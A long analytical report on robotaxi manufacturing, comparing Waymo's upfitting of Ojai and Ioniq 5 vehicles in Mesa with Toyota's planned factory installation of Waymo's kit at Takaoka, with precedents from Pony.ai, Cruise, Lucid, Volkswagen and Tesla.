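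But the Mesa plant may not have kept up. Waymo had about 300 Ojais in its commercial fleet when it opened the model to all riders in Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, according to AutoTechInsight's *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets* (2026). Together with the 684 finished cars at Mesa, that means the plant had completed at least about 1,000, assuming the two figures are from about the same time. It could have completed at most about 2,900, which is the number of imports minus the 269 unfinished cars. In either case, Mesa was producing more than a workshop would, but still far fewer than tens of thousands of cars a year.

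Electrek concluded from the August count that Waymo was limited only by how fast it could put finished cars to work, not by production or conversion. The 684 finished cars support this, but about 1,950 of the imported Ojais were neither on the lot nor in the commercial fleet. Some were surely in testing or at depots in cities that hadn't opened yet, but others could have been parked unconverted near a port, where the aerial photographs would miss them. If Electrek is right, installing kits faster, whether at Mesa or Takaoka, would not by itself put more robotaxis on the road.

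### The Ojai

Unlike Waymo's earlier cars, the Ojai was designed for ride-hailing, by Waymo and Zeekr, a company owned by the Chinese carmaker Geely. The two announced their partnership in 2021, as Bloomberg's *Waymo to Deploy Robotaxi Built With Zeekr to Expand Public Rides* (2026) recounts, and the public first rode in an Ojai about five years later. It has four seats, a flat floor, a low step and doors that slide apart. Waymo added braille labels and a handle built into the seat for people who need support getting in. The steering wheel is removable, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build, harder to break*.

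The Ojai still has to go through a second factory. Zeekr builds it in Ningbo, on China's east coast, without any self-driving hardware or software, and ships it to Mesa to be fitted with the kit. The Next Web contrasts the Ojai with robotaxis "retrofitted from an existing car". That is true of its design but could mislead readers about its assembly, because the sensors and computers go in after the vehicle has left the carmaker, as they did on the I-PACE.

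The vehicles that arrive from Ningbo are also incomplete. The Next Web describes "stripped-down bodies", and Popa (2026), in *Hyundai's answer to the EV slowdown is building tens of thousands*, calls them "stripped shells". Both connect this to American tariffs, which depend on the value of the imported goods. Neither lists the missing parts, so it is hard to know how much of the work on an Ojai in Mesa is installing self-driving hardware and how much is ordinary car assembly. Workers probably have fewer finished parts to remove before they start, though.

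### The Ioniq 5

By contrast, Hyundai's Ioniq 5 is a family car that anyone can buy, although Electrek calls it Waymo's "second purpose-built vehicle". At the factory near Savannah, Georgia, Hyundai prepares the car to drive itself by adding equipment including backup steering, backup braking and power doors. The car then travels some 3,000 kilometres to Arizona to get its sensors and computers.

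CleanTechnica's *Hyundai Partners With Waymo To Produce An IONIQ 5 Robotaxi* (2026), an account of a Hyundai-funded visit to the Georgia plant, reports an estimate by Hyundai's head of driver assistance and autonomous driving that his company's part would be about 90% of the build and Magna's upfitting the other 10%. He doesn't seem to have specified what the percentages measure. Hyundai's share could easily be that high if counted in parts, but it might be lower in working hours, because Hyundai's line is fast and highly mechanised while Mesa has relied on manual work.

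At the start of the visit, Hyundai described the car as the first robotaxi that a carmaker would produce entirely, but it softened the claim when the reporter asked for details. The original claim would have been wrong, because the kit is installed 3,000 kilometres away. In announcements like this, "build" can mean anything from supplying a prepared car to handing over a working robotaxi.

The Ioniq 5 project has moved more slowly than some readers expected from the first announcement. Road testing began in late 2025, as planned, and Levin noted in *Waymo's Hyundai Ioniq 5 Robotaxis Hit The Road For Testing* that Waymo was growing rapidly at the time. In the summer of 2026, Waymo was only beginning to let the car drive itself, with a specialist on board (Waymo, 2026).

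It is unclear when regular deliveries started. 최 (2026), in *호세 무뇨스 현대차 "웨이모에 로보택시 인도 시작⋯자율주행 선구자 될 것*, reports that Hyundai's chief executive, José Muñoz, told a Korean reporter in New York on 1 October that deliveries to Waymo had begun "this quarter". 김 (2026), in *호세 무뇨스 현대차 CEO “웨이모에 아이오닉 5 내달 공급…해외 수출도*, reported for Korea's Electronic Times that Muñoz gave the start as December when he spoke in mid-November. He most likely meant different batches. Waymo must have received some cars well before October, because a dozen finished ones were in Mesa in August, and December could be the start of the larger commercial supply.

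### The reported order for 50,000 cars

Many articles say that Waymo will buy 50,000 Ioniq 5s by 2028. Neither Hyundai nor Waymo has confirmed this number.

The report began with Gasgoo, a Chinese automotive news site. Electrek's *Hyundai is reportedly looking to supply Waymo with 50,000 IONIQ 5* (2026) repeated it cautiously in February, calling the deal a "potential order" and adding "if it goes through". The headline of AutoTechInsight's *Hyundai to supply Waymo with 50,000 Ioniq 5 autonomous vehicles by 2028* presents the deal as settled, although the text says Hyundai is "reportedly planning" it. The $2.5 billion value usually given for the deal isn't independent evidence, since it is just 50,000 cars multiplied by an estimated $50,000 each. In April, after its visit to Georgia, CleanTechnica wrote that the partnership "could see" Waymo buying 50,000 cars over the next few years, but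 didn't attribute the figure to anyone at Hyundai.

The companies' own statements have been vaguer. When they announced the partnership in October 2024, they promised a "significant volume over multiple years", but Automotive World noted that they gave no specific numbers. In September 2026, Muñoz told an audience in San Jose that Hyundai would build "tens of thousands" of Ioniq 5s for Waymo, according to Popa. In November he spoke of a considerable volume that would be "only the beginning", but again gave no figure.

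Hyundai has confirmed only the order of magnitude, in a chief executive's remarks at an event. "Tens of thousands" could mean 50,000 cars or 20,000. The 2028 deadline is unconfirmed and would be very hard to meet. If the main deliveries begin in December 2026 and the deadline is the end of 2028, Hyundai would have to supply about 2,000 cars a month for 25 months, which a plant like Hyundai's could probably manage. Mesa would have to fit kits to about 95 Ioniq 5s every working day, about six times the rate at which Ojais were arriving in 2026, while still finishing Ojais. Fulfilling the reported order therefore depends on Mesa reaching its promised capacity soon, or on Waymo opening another site.

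Muñoz also said in November that some of the cars would be exported. If Waymo fits their kits in Mesa, a car bound for London would travel west to Arizona before leaving for Europe. Waymo might instead fit the kits abroad, but it hasn't announced a plant for that.

### How much preparation the carmaker does

The vehicles can be roughly ordered by how much the carmaker prepares them for self-driving and how much work is left for the upfitter. The bZ4X is included for comparison, based on what Toyota and Waymo have announced.

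| Vehicle | Original purpose | Known preparation by the carmaker | Where the kit goes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaguar I-PACE | Private car | Openings in the panels and a roof plate, made before the car reached Mesa | Mesa |
| Zeekr Ojai | Robotaxi | Cabin and doors for riders, and a stripped-down body | Mesa |
| Hyundai Ioniq 5 | Private car | Backup steering and braking, power doors | Mesa |
| Toyota bZ4X | Private car | Automatic doors and a power liftgate; no details yet on backups | Takaoka |

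The I-PACE is closest to a standard car that a company other than its maker modifies heavily, and the Pacifica is probably similar. But even the I-PACEs that arrived in Mesa differed somewhat from those in Jaguar's showrooms. Waymo has moved gradually from converting ordinary cars to buying special ones, with carmakers doing a growing share of the work.

The Ojai is the hardest of the four vehicles to rank by how well it was prepared for use as a robotaxi. It is the best prepared for passengers because its cabin wasn't adapted from a family car. However, there is stronger public evidence that the Ioniq 5 was prepared for Waymo's equipment, because Hyundai has described the backups it installs. A vehicle can have doors and a floor suited to a taxi but still need every sensor fitted at another factory, while an ordinary-looking crossover may leave the production line ready for the Waymo Driver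 to be installed.

On this scale the bZ4X would probably sit near the Ioniq 5 in its preparation.

### What upfitting does well

Upfitting wastes effort, as with the bumpers, but it has given Waymo a freedom that would be hard to match on a carmaker's production line.

Waymo designed the Mesa plant to handle several models, and in less than two years it has gone from I-PACEs to Ojais to the first Ioniq 5s. Workers there move from car to car with hand tools, so they can handle a small batch without much trouble, such as the 12 Ioniq 5s in the August photographs. On a line that makes hundreds of vehicles a day, 12 special ones could require their own parts deliveries, instructions and training, all for a morning's production. Electrek says that Waymo builds "a Driver, not a vehicle", so the same sixth-generation system can go into both Zeekr's Ojai and Hyundai's Ioniq 5. Keeping the work in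 one place also lets workers quickly apply what they learn on one model, such as a better way to route a cable, to the next.

Waymo can also change its hardware without asking a carmaker to change its production line. When Waymo moved from the fifth-generation kit to the sixth, it could make most of the resulting changes in its own plant. However, pre-cut openings, cooling pipes and the roof mounting limit such changes because they tie a base vehicle to a particular arrangement of sensors. Waymo can easily fit a better chip in the same housing, but putting a lidar in a new place could require the carmaker to make changes, increasingly so as carmakers prepare more of the car in advance.

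The arrangement carries less risk for the carmaker. Hyundai makes a variant of a car it already sells, and if Waymo's orders fall short, it can make more of the ordinary version instead. It doesn't have to train its workers on another company's sensors or find room for calibration equipment that nobody else would use. Waymo can keep the details of its hardware inside a building that it and Magna control.

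Upfitting let Waymo plan to keep producing I-PACE robotaxis after Jaguar dropped the model. Waymo already had a stock of the cars and could convert them at its own pace, although this tied up a lot of money in cars parked in the desert. But if a kit can only be installed while a car is on the carmaker's site, the last robotaxi has to be finished at about the same time as the last car.

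## What changes when the equipment is installed at Takaoka?

### The plant and its electric line

Toyota has built cars at Takaoka since September 1966. The site covers about 1.3 square kilometres and had 4,337 employees at the end of March 2026, according to Toyota's (2026) annual report to American regulators. It has two assembly lines and a factory for battery packs. In August 2025, Toyota set aside Line 1 for battery-electric cars and moved Corolla production from there to other plants, according to *A Workplace for All* (2025), an article in the company's online magazine, Toyota Times. Line 2 still builds the RAV4, the Harrier and other models.

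Takaoka has built the bZ4X only since the second half of 2025. The conversion of Line 1 began in August, and by 1 December the line was making only the facelifted bZ4X. As of May 2026, Toyota's *Production Sites* (2026) also lists another electric crossover, the C-HR+, at Takaoka. The C-HR+ almost certainly shares Line 1 with the bZ4X. Toyota also builds the bZ4X at Motomachi, another plant in Toyota City, according to the same list, so it had a choice of sites for the robotaxi.

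Latam Mobility's *Toyota Opens Exclusive Electric Vehicle Production Line in Japan*, a press report, estimates the electric line's capacity at 100,000 cars a year. Toyota's own history of the plant, Toyota Times' *Takaoka, the Plant That Produced Some of Toyota's Best-Loved Models* (2025), puts the plant's past output at under 200,000 cars a year after Line 2 stopped in 2010 and nearly 400,000 after it restarted in 2013.

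Both lines build cars that differ from one another. Each painted body arrives at final assembly with a paper instruction sheet listing the parts each section must fit. Toyota Times reports that Takaoka is replacing these sheets with tablets and wrist devices that show workers only what they need. Since Toyota rebuilt Line 1 in 2007, staff in a separate yard have picked out the parts for each car and sent them to the line as a set, according to *Section 7. The Functions that Supported Globalization*, a chapter of the company's official history.

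A robotaxi could therefore come down the line with its own instructions and parts, much as a car with a better stereo does. But these systems only handle differences in parts, and it is harder to manage cars that need different amounts of work. Toyota has found this at Motomachi, where battery, hydrogen, hybrid and petrol cars share a line, and it acknowledges that the changing tasks and postures there burden workers more than usual.

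### The main line or a separate area

"Under one roof" could mean either of two layouts. Workers could install the hardware kit on the main line, between ordinary jobs such as fitting seats and bumpers. Or someone could drive the complete or nearly complete bZ4X to another part of the plant, where a team would install the kit while the car is parked.

The companies have not published the layout. iMagazine inferred that the work would happen on the main line, and describes robots assembling the body, installing the battery and calibrating Waymo's sensors there. This description doesn't fit Takaoka very well, since welding, painting and final assembly are separate operations.

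Takaoka has used a separate line for an unusual car before. It began building the first Prius in December 1997. According to Toyota Times, the car's hybrid system needed special equipment at every step from stamping to assembly, so Toyota set up a temporary low-volume line. Toyota chose Takaoka partly because the plant already made three popular models and would stay busy even if the Prius sold badly. The same reasoning would apply to a robotaxi with uncertain orders. The Prius is only a loose precedent, though, because it was an entirely new car, while the robotaxi shares most of its parts with a car that Line 1 already makes.

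### Two hours of extra work

Takt time is the interval at which cars leave an assembly line, and it limits how long the work at each station can take. If a car leaves every minute, each worker has about a minute before the next one arrives.

Suppose the kit adds two hours of work for one person, and a car leaves the line every minute. If every car receives the kit, Toyota has to split the job into 120 one-minute pieces. The line would need about 120 more stations with one worker at each, or 30 with four workers at each. Either way, it would need 120 more workers. At six metres a car, 30 stations would lengthen the line by 180 metres.

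The effect of installing the equipment at Takaoka depends on the line's speed. Line 1 could produce a car every 50 seconds after it was rebuilt in 2007, but its speed may have changed with the switch to electric cars. If the press estimate of 100,000 cars a year is right, and the plant works two eight-hour shifts on 250 days a year, a car leaves every 2.4 minutes on average.

| Time between cars | Positions for two hours of extra work | Places on the line with four people per car |
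|---|---|---|
| 50 seconds | 144 | 36 |
| 1 minute | 120 | 30 |
| 2.4 minutes | 50 | about 13 |

A separate area would need as much room if every car were a robotaxi. Cars would still arrive every minute and stay for two hours, so the area would hold 120 at a time, with one person working on each. The two layouts differ only when robotaxis are a small share of production, as they almost certainly will be at first.

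Suppose 20 of the 480 cars built in an eight-hour shift are robotaxis, or one every 24 minutes. A separate area then needs five bays, because each installation takes 120 minutes and a new robotaxi arrives every 24. The main line still needs all 120 positions, because each piece of the job must have its own place on the line. The worker at each position would do one minute of robotaxi work and then wait 23 minutes for the next robotaxi. Without the extra positions, the line would have to stop for two hours for each robotaxi, long enough to build 120 other cars.

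Carmakers can soften this by spacing out the cars that need more work, or by sending a spare team to walk beside a car and do the extra jobs as it moves. Both work well when the difference is a few minutes. With two hours of extra work, the spare team would spend much of the shift in the regular workers' way.

Two hours is illustrative, and the real job may take much longer. In 2025 dozens of people at Waymo's plant in Mesa were aiming for about six cars a shift. If "dozens" meant 36 people working eight hours, each car would take 48 hours of labour. This is a very rough estimate, and it includes removing new parts and putting them back, which Takaoka could avoid. But even a quarter of it, 12 hours, would be 720 one-minute pieces.

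Toyota is therefore unlikely to install the whole kit on the main line unless robotaxis become a large share of its output. A mixture of the two layouts seems most likely. Workers on the main line could lay the cables and coolant pipes, which are hard to add later, and a team in a separate area could install the computers and most of the sensors. This is an engineering inference, and preassembly could change it. If the roof sensors arrive as one finished unit that needs only a few bolts and two or three plugs, fitting them might take minutes, and much more of the work could move to the main line.

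### From the bare body to the finished robotaxi

Toyota and Waymo have not described the installation steps, but the usual order of work in a car plant suggests what could change.

Toyota can first prepare for the equipment when it stamps and welds the body, by building in the sensor mounts. The mounts then go through the paint shop with the rest of the body and get the same protection against rust. A stiff mount welded in the right place also varies less from car to car than a bracket bolted on later. However, an automaker can prepare the body even if the equipment is installed elsewhere, as Jaguar did by pre-cutting openings for the I-PACE.

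Even small jobs in the body and paint shops would have to change for robotaxis. Each body at Takaoka has about 30 holes left over from earlier production steps, and the plant has been training a robot to cover them with adhesive patches to keep water out of the cabin. On a robotaxi, some holes would have to stay open for cables. The robot would have to distinguish robotaxi bodies from others, or a worker would have to peel off a patch later to run a cable.

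Installing the wiring at Takaoka would probably save the most labour. At the start of final assembly the body is an empty shell, and a worker can lay a cable from the trunk to the roof. Carpet, roof lining and plastic trim later cover that route. If workers lay Waymo's cables before then, nobody has to remove the trim to fit them, and an inspector can see whether a cable is trapped or badly routed. Laying the cables on the main line would help even if the sensors were installed elsewhere.

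Workers at Takaoka could attach the sensors to a bumper at a bench and send it to the line complete, instead of taking off a new bumper as workers do in Mesa. If Toyota installs the equipment in a separate area, it could leave the bumper off until the car gets there, because a car that travels a few hundred metres indoors doesn't need the protection it would need on a ship. But if Toyota finishes each robotaxi as an ordinary bZ4X first, perhaps to keep the main line simple, the team in the separate area will have to take new parts off, as in Mesa.

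Inspectors could check the car and the kit together at the end of the process. Takaoka already photographs the underside of each car during assembly, and staff compare the pictures with a reference image on a monitor. A robotaxi with extra coolant pipes would need its own reference image, but the method would be the same. With one set of records, an engineer investigating a loose connector could find out which worker fitted it, on which day, and which other cars might have the same fault, without matching the records of two companies as is necessary when two plants do the work.

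The layout decides how many of these benefits Takaoka would get.

| Change from upfitting | On the main line | In a separate area |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor mounts designed into the body | Yes | Yes |
| Cables laid before the trim | Yes | Only if workers lay them on the main line first |
| No removal of new parts | Yes | Only if the car arrives without those parts |
| One quality system | Probably | Probably, but less so if Waymo's own staff install the kit |
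| No trip to a second plant | Yes | Yes |

Only the last of these follows directly from the announcement. A robotaxi bound for Britain would still have to be shipped, probably from Toyota's ship-loading centre in Tokai City, in the same prefecture as Takaoka, or from a nearby port. The voyage could damage the expensive electronics already installed in a bZ4X, a risk that didn't arise with the I-PACE because it crossed the ocean without them. Someone in Britain would probably have to check the sensors' angles again before the car could carry riders.

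### Parts, calibration and software

Factory installation also gives Takaoka a new task, which is making sure Waymo's parts arrive in the same order as the robotaxis. A roof unit that arrives a day late at Mesa leaves one car waiting, but on a moving line the car has to go on without the part and return for it later, or the cars behind it have to stop.

Takaoka is well equipped to sort the roughly 30,000 parts in an ordinary car. An automatic storage system on the assembly lines sorts deliveries by type and by the stage where workers need them. Toyota Times reports that the system has cut the distance some workers walk from as much as 15 kilometres a day to about 2.7. The kit would add relatively few parts, but it would be harder to maintain a supply of specialised electronics that only one customer uses. If a lidar is faulty, Toyota can't take a replacement from the RAV4 line. Waymo would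 probably keep a stock near the plant because, although Toyota prefers small inventories, holding spares is cheaper than stopping the line.

Sensor calibration needs its own bay. Carmakers already calibrate the cameras and radar used for ordinary driver assistance at the end of the line, so calibration won't be new to Takaoka, but a robotaxi has many more sensors. If calibration took ten minutes and a robotaxi arrived every 24 minutes, one bay would be enough. If the line finished a car every minute and every car were a robotaxi, the plant would need ten bays.

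Loading the software takes time too. A 100-gigabyte package, another illustrative figure, would take about 13 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Security may matter more than speed, because Waymo will want to control who can copy its software and the digital keys that identify each car. Waymo could bring its own closed network into the plant, or load only a test program at Takaoka and the driving software at a depot near where the car will work. Toyota and Waymo's announcement covers only the hardware, so it is consistent with either arrangement.

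The plant will also need people who know the equipment. Each division at Takaoka has a training centre where experienced workers teach practical skills, according to Toyota Times, and Waymo's technicians could presumably teach there. Fitting a cable harness is close to what the assembly workers already do, but finding out why a lidar and a camera give different positions for the same target takes a different skill, and Waymo may well keep its own staff at the plant for that.

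A separate area could also make it easier for Waymo to keep outsiders away from its hardware. Toyota already practices this kind of secrecy at Takaoka, where it doesn't normally show the public the inside of the battery factory.

### When Waymo changes the hardware

At Takaoka, unlike at Mesa, a change to the kit has to fit Toyota's schedule. Someone has to check that the new part fits the car, update the instructions and the parts sets, train the workers and build a few trial cars. Suppliers also need to know which robotaxi will get the new part first, so that old stock runs out at about the right time.

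A better chip in the same housing might require only a new part number, but moving a lidar could mean changing the tools that stamp or weld the body. Carmakers try to save changes of that size for a facelift or a new model. Toyota launched the bZ4X in 2022 and facelifted it in 2025, while Waymo presented its fifth-generation kit in 2020 and its sixth in 2024. The intervals are similar, but the dates don't match. Waymo might have to choose between waiting for the next facelift and paying Toyota to change the tools early.

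Government approval may slow changes further. Under type approval, the government approves a vehicle design, so its inspectors don't have to test each car before it goes on sale. If Toyota obtains approval for the bZ4X with the kit installed, a change that affects braking, the car's dimensions or the automated driving system could require the authorities to review the design again. Factory installation would probably tie Toyota's approval more closely to Waymo's hardware, although Waymo would have to deal with regulators after upfitting too.

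Toyota is unlikely to let a partner change an approved car informally, given what happened at Hino, a truck maker that was its subsidiary until April 2026. Japan's transport ministry revoked some of Hino's type approvals because of past misconduct in its applications for engine certification. That misconduct involved emissions and fuel economy, not sensors.

Toyota and Waymo could avoid the problem by separating the parts that change slowly from those that change quickly. Toyota could build in mounts, pipes and a power supply with spare capacity, and Waymo could design later sensors and computers to fit them. Most revisions would then affect only the separate area, not the main line. Engineers would probably prefer this arrangement, but the spare capacity adds weight and cost to every car, and nobody can be sure which kind of sensor Waymo will want in five years.

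### Who answers for a defect

With upfitting, Waymo or Magna can inspect the base vehicle when it arrives, and the carmaker or the shipper is responsible for any damage already there. At Takaoka there may be no such handover, because Toyota's workers might install a Waymo part before the base vehicle is finished. Knowing when a fault arose would then no longer show who was responsible for it.

If water leaks in under the roof unit and ruins a computer, Toyota may have made the roof opening slightly too large, Waymo may have specified the wrong seal, its supplier may have delivered a bad batch, or a worker may have tightened the bolts in the wrong order. Different companies could be at fault, and two of these causes could be present at once. The partners would therefore need to agree in advance on the size of the opening, the force on the bolts and the test that shows the roof is watertight.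 Detailed records from the line would help settle most disputes.

A sensor that points the wrong way is more serious, because it could contribute to a crash. The cause might be a weak mount, a faulty calibration, or a bump in a car park months later, and the software might also have failed to notice the error. If Toyota's staff did the work, Toyota would know most about the mount and the calibration, but Waymo would hold the driving data. Neither company could investigate properly without the other's records, so access to them is an important part of any contract.

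How the companies divide costs is also separate from what they owe other people. Japan's Product Liability Act lets someone injured by a defective product claim against the makers of both the finished product and the faulty part. If Toyota builds the complete robotaxi, it could face a claim over a sensor that Waymo designed, and then try to recover the money from Waymo. Similarly, in a recall, Toyota would probably have to deal with the transport ministry if it held the approval for the complete car, even though the affected cars were in Waymo's depots and Waymo's technicians were best able to repair them.

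Toyota has an organisation for handling such problems. Its Japanese annual report describes a Chief Quality Officer who directs regional quality officers around the world, and lists quality assurance liabilities among the company's most important accounting estimates. If Toyota takes responsibility for the kit, it will have to estimate how often Waymo's sensors fail in cars that may run for sixteen hours a day, which it has little experience of doing. It could instead guarantee only its own parts and workmanship and leave the sensors and computers to Waymo, as a carmaker probably would with upfitting.

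Neither Toyota's English release nor its Japanese one mentions warranties, recalls or liability, so the announcement establishes little about how Toyota and Waymo will divide responsibility. Toyota would presumably answer for the base vehicle and Waymo for the software, but it is unclear which company would answer for the installation.

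## What happened when other companies built robotaxis in a carmaker's plant?

Toyota already builds a robotaxi version of the bZ4X at a plant in China, with a different self-driving company. This is the closest precedent for Takaoka. The car became available to the public on 16 November 2026, seventeen days after Toyota announced its deal with Waymo. General Motors, Lucid, Volkswagen and Tesla have also built robotaxis in a carmaker's plant or planned to, and their projects help show which outcomes are specific to Toyota and which are common.

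### Pony.ai's bZ4X

Pony.ai, a Chinese developer of self-driving systems for taxis and trucks, has worked with Toyota since 2019, at first on Lexus cars and Sienna minivans. In 2023, Pony.ai and two Toyota companies announced an investment of 1 billion yuan in a joint venture to support the development, production and operation of robotaxis (Monika, 2026, *Pony.ai, Toyota launch public L4 service with Gen-7 bZ4X Robotaxi in Guangzhou*). Toyota owns one of the two companies, GAC Toyota, jointly with the Guangzhou carmaker GAC. GAC Toyota builds the bZ4X in Guangzhou under the name Bozhi 4X.

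The partners began working together while they were still defining the vehicle. Pony.ai drew up a list of requirements, including redundancy, based on its experience of running robotaxis, and the companies developed the driving system and the car together. Unlike Toyota and Waymo, they have said their car has a redundant control system designed for Level 4.

Production of Pony.ai's bZ4X robotaxi started later than planned. In April 2025, Pony.ai presented its seventh-generation system on three models, the bZ4X, BAIC's Arcfox Alpha T5 and GAC's Aion V. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Pony.ai debuts new robotaxi system at Auto Shanghai* (2025), production of all three was due to start that year. The Arcfox and the Aion were carrying paying passengers by November 2025, but the first production bZ4X didn't leave GAC Toyota's fifth production line until 9 February 2026. The companies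 haven't explained the delay. Building in a carmaker's plant can't be the whole reason, because the Arcfox and the Aion also come from projects between Pony.ai and carmakers.

The kit is installed at the factory. Pony.ai and Toyota say they designed the car for factory production, not for conversion after assembly. Monika reports in *First mass-produced Bozhi 4X Robotaxi rolls off line* that GAC Toyota and Pony.ai developed the production line together, with its own processes for production management, quality and safety. This could mean a separate line for robotaxis, or extra procedures on a line that also builds ordinary cars. Pony.ai's *Pony.ai and Toyota Advance Robotaxi Commercialization with Mass-Produced bZ4X Robotaxis* (2026) describes the production work as a collaboration between the two companies, without specifying whose employees install the sensors. Both questions are also open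 at Takaoka, and the Chinese plant doesn't show which layout Toyota prefers.

### How many bZ4X robotaxis Pony.ai has

None of the partners has published the number of bZ4X robotaxis built so far. In February, Pony.ai planned to produce more than 1,000 in 2026. (Monika's article from the same month mentions "thousands", probably a mistranslation of a Chinese phrase for a fleet on the scale of a thousand.) *Pony.ai und Toyota starten bZ4X-Robotaxi in Guangzhou* (Schock, 2026) reports that the partners were still aiming for about 1,000 cars in November, but gives no date for the target and no figure for the fleet in Guangzhou. The companies may have dropped the 2026 deadline, or the short news item may have omitted it.

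The target of 1,000 cars between 9 February and the end of December was modest for a carmaker, at four or five per working day. An ordinary assembly line, at one car a minute, builds that many in five minutes. The target rate is also well below the 15 or so Ojais per working day that Waymo was importing for upfitting in 2026. If GAC Toyota misses the target, the speed of its assembly line is unlikely to be the cause.

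Pony.ai's overall fleet has grown quickly. It had 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September 2026, according to the company's third-quarter results, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), and Pony.ai was aiming for 3,500 by the end of the year. In February the goal had been "more than 3,000", so the company raised its target while the bZ4X was still in testing. Other models must have provided the service until November. One of them, the Arcfox, was also built in a carmaker's plant. BAIC and Pony.ai developed and manufactured it jointly, and *Pony.ai and BAIC BJEV Deepen Strategic Partnership* reports that more than 600 had been built by January 2026, within about nine months of the model's debut.

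The Arcfox is therefore better evidence than the bZ4X that a carmaker and a self-driving company can build hundreds of robotaxis together, though neither car yet shows that they can build tens of thousands.

After the first bZ4X left the line, another nine months passed before the public could ride in one. Pony.ai spent at least part of that time testing the car on public roads, even though it already ran a driverless service in Guangzhou with the same seventh-generation system. Waymo will have to test a new model in a new country, so nine months looks like a reasonable lower estimate for the wait with Takaoka's first cars, unless Waymo can start with prototypes built elsewhere.

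### What Pony.ai reports about cost

Pony.ai says the parts for its seventh-generation kit (the bill of materials) cost 70% less than those for the previous generation. The figure excludes the base vehicle and the labour of installing the kit, and Pony.ai's February release gives no amount in yuan or dollars.

Pony.ai's 70% cost reduction probably came from cheaper sensors and computers. Factory installation can't explain it, because Pony.ai announced the reduction in April 2025, ten months before the first bZ4X left the plant, and it applies to the same kit on all three models. Using a carmaker's plant may have brought further savings by reducing labour and faults, but the partners have published no figure for that.

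Pony.ai also reports that its robotaxis in Guangzhou and Shenzhen earn more per vehicle than they cost to run. 虎嗅网's *小马智行2026年Q3营收2.99亿元创新高，Robotaxi收入同比增长165.4%但盈利未转正* (2026) points out that this calculation excludes research at headquarters, the cost of starting up in new cities and expansion abroad. The company as a whole loses money. Its operating expenses in the third quarter were $76.6 million on revenue of $44.6 million. Divided among 2,768 robotaxis, those expenses are almost $28,000 per car in three months, although some of the money went to the company's trucks.

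Insurance, one of the running costs, fell 19% at renewal for a seventh-generation car, to about 40% of the premium for a taxi with a human driver. Pony.ai credits its safety record, so the drop may have nothing to do with how the cars are built.

### General Motors and Cruise

General Motors (GM) tried factory installation almost a decade before Toyota and Waymo announced it. GM bought Cruise, a self-driving company in San Francisco, in 2016. In June 2017, GM announced that it had built 130 self-driving test versions of the Chevrolet Bolt, a small electric car, at its Orion plant in Michigan, which also built the ordinary Bolt. The following year, GM said it would invest $100 million in Orion and a second plant, Brownstown, to produce a later version, with Brownstown assembling the roof modules and Orion building the cars. Similar preassembly could move more of the work at Takaoka onto the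 main line.

Production was never the main obstacle. GM planned to put a Bolt without a steering wheel into service in 2019, but in July of that year Cruise postponed its launch because it needed more testing. Cruise didn't start charging for driverless rides in San Francisco until 2022. Its fleet recall in November 2023 covered 950 cars, fewer than the Orion plant could have built in a few weeks at an ordinary carmaker's pace.

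On 2 October 2023, a car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later, California regulators suspended Cruise's driverless permits, finding the cars unsafe for public roads and accusing the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise then stopped driverless operations across the country.

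GM was by then building a second robotaxi at its Factory Zero plant in Detroit, a boxy shuttle called the Origin that was designed without a steering wheel or pedals. Dan Ammann, Cruise's chief executive when the Origin was unveiled, had said that at scale it would cost about half as much to build as a conventional electric SUV. But American safety standards assume that a car has manual controls, so GM needed an exemption to deploy the Origin commercially. It applied in 2022 to deploy up to 2,500 a year and never received the exemption. GM paused production in November 2023, after building hundreds of Origins, because there was no robotaxi service in which to use them. In July 2024 it dropped the model in favour of a new Bolt, citing regulatory uncertainty and the Bolt's lower cost per car.

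In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business, after spending more than $10 billion on it. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The main lesson for Toyota is the risk of tying up money early in a special model, which GM found hard to repurpose when the service stalled. Toyota reduces that risk by starting from an ordinary bZ4X.

### Lucid and Volkswagen

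The American carmaker Lucid, the self-driving company Nuro and the ride-hailing company Uber announced a robotaxi in July 2025. Their arrangement resembles Toyota's with Waymo but divides the roles among three companies. Lucid builds the Gravity, a large electric SUV, and installs Nuro's hardware on its own assembly line in Arizona. Nuro supplies the driving system, and Uber or its fleet partners own and operate the cars. The companies originally planned at least 20,000 cars over six years, with a first launch in 2026. In January 2026, they showed the production version, said that road tests had begun the previous month, and expected production to start later that year.

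Lucid's plan is the clearest public commitment to the main line among these projects, and the company's size helps explain it. The plan works out to about 3,300 robotaxis a year, nearly a fifth of the roughly 18,000 cars Lucid built in 2025. Robotaxis will almost certainly start as a much smaller share of Takaoka's output, so Lucid's choice is weak evidence about what Toyota will do.

The companies gave no price per robotaxi when they announced the project. Uber agreed to invest $300 million in Lucid, but that money bought shares in the carmaker, so dividing it by 20,000 cars would not give the price of each one.

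Volkswagen's robotaxi is the ID. Buzz AD, a version of the electric van that it builds in Hannover. The driving system comes from Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance technology, and uses 13 cameras, nine lidars and five radars. Volkswagen presented the production version in June 2025 and planned to offer it to transport operators together with fleet-management software. In April 2025, Uber had agreed to deploy thousands of the vans in American cities over a decade, starting in Los Angeles in 2026.

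Volkswagen was ready to build the ID. Buzz AD before its partner's driving system was ready. It originally developed the van with Argo AI, a self-driving company it owned jointly with Ford, and aimed to start a commercial service in Hamburg in 2025. Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo in October 2022. Volkswagen still had a van and a plant to build it in, but it needed another company's driving system, with different sensors and computers, and had to redo much of the testing. Toyota faces some of the same risk with Waymo, but the risk is smaller because Waymo already runs a large driverless service, which Argo never did.

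### Tesla's Cybercab

Tesla makes both the car and the driving system, so no kit passes from one company to another. It builds the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, at its plant in Austin, Texas. The driving system relies mainly on cameras and has no lidar, so there are fewer parts to install and calibrate than on a Waymo car. Tesla also uses the Model Y, an ordinary family car, as a robotaxi. Every Model Y leaves the factory with cameras and a driving computer, so the few that become robotaxis don't add hours of work to the line.

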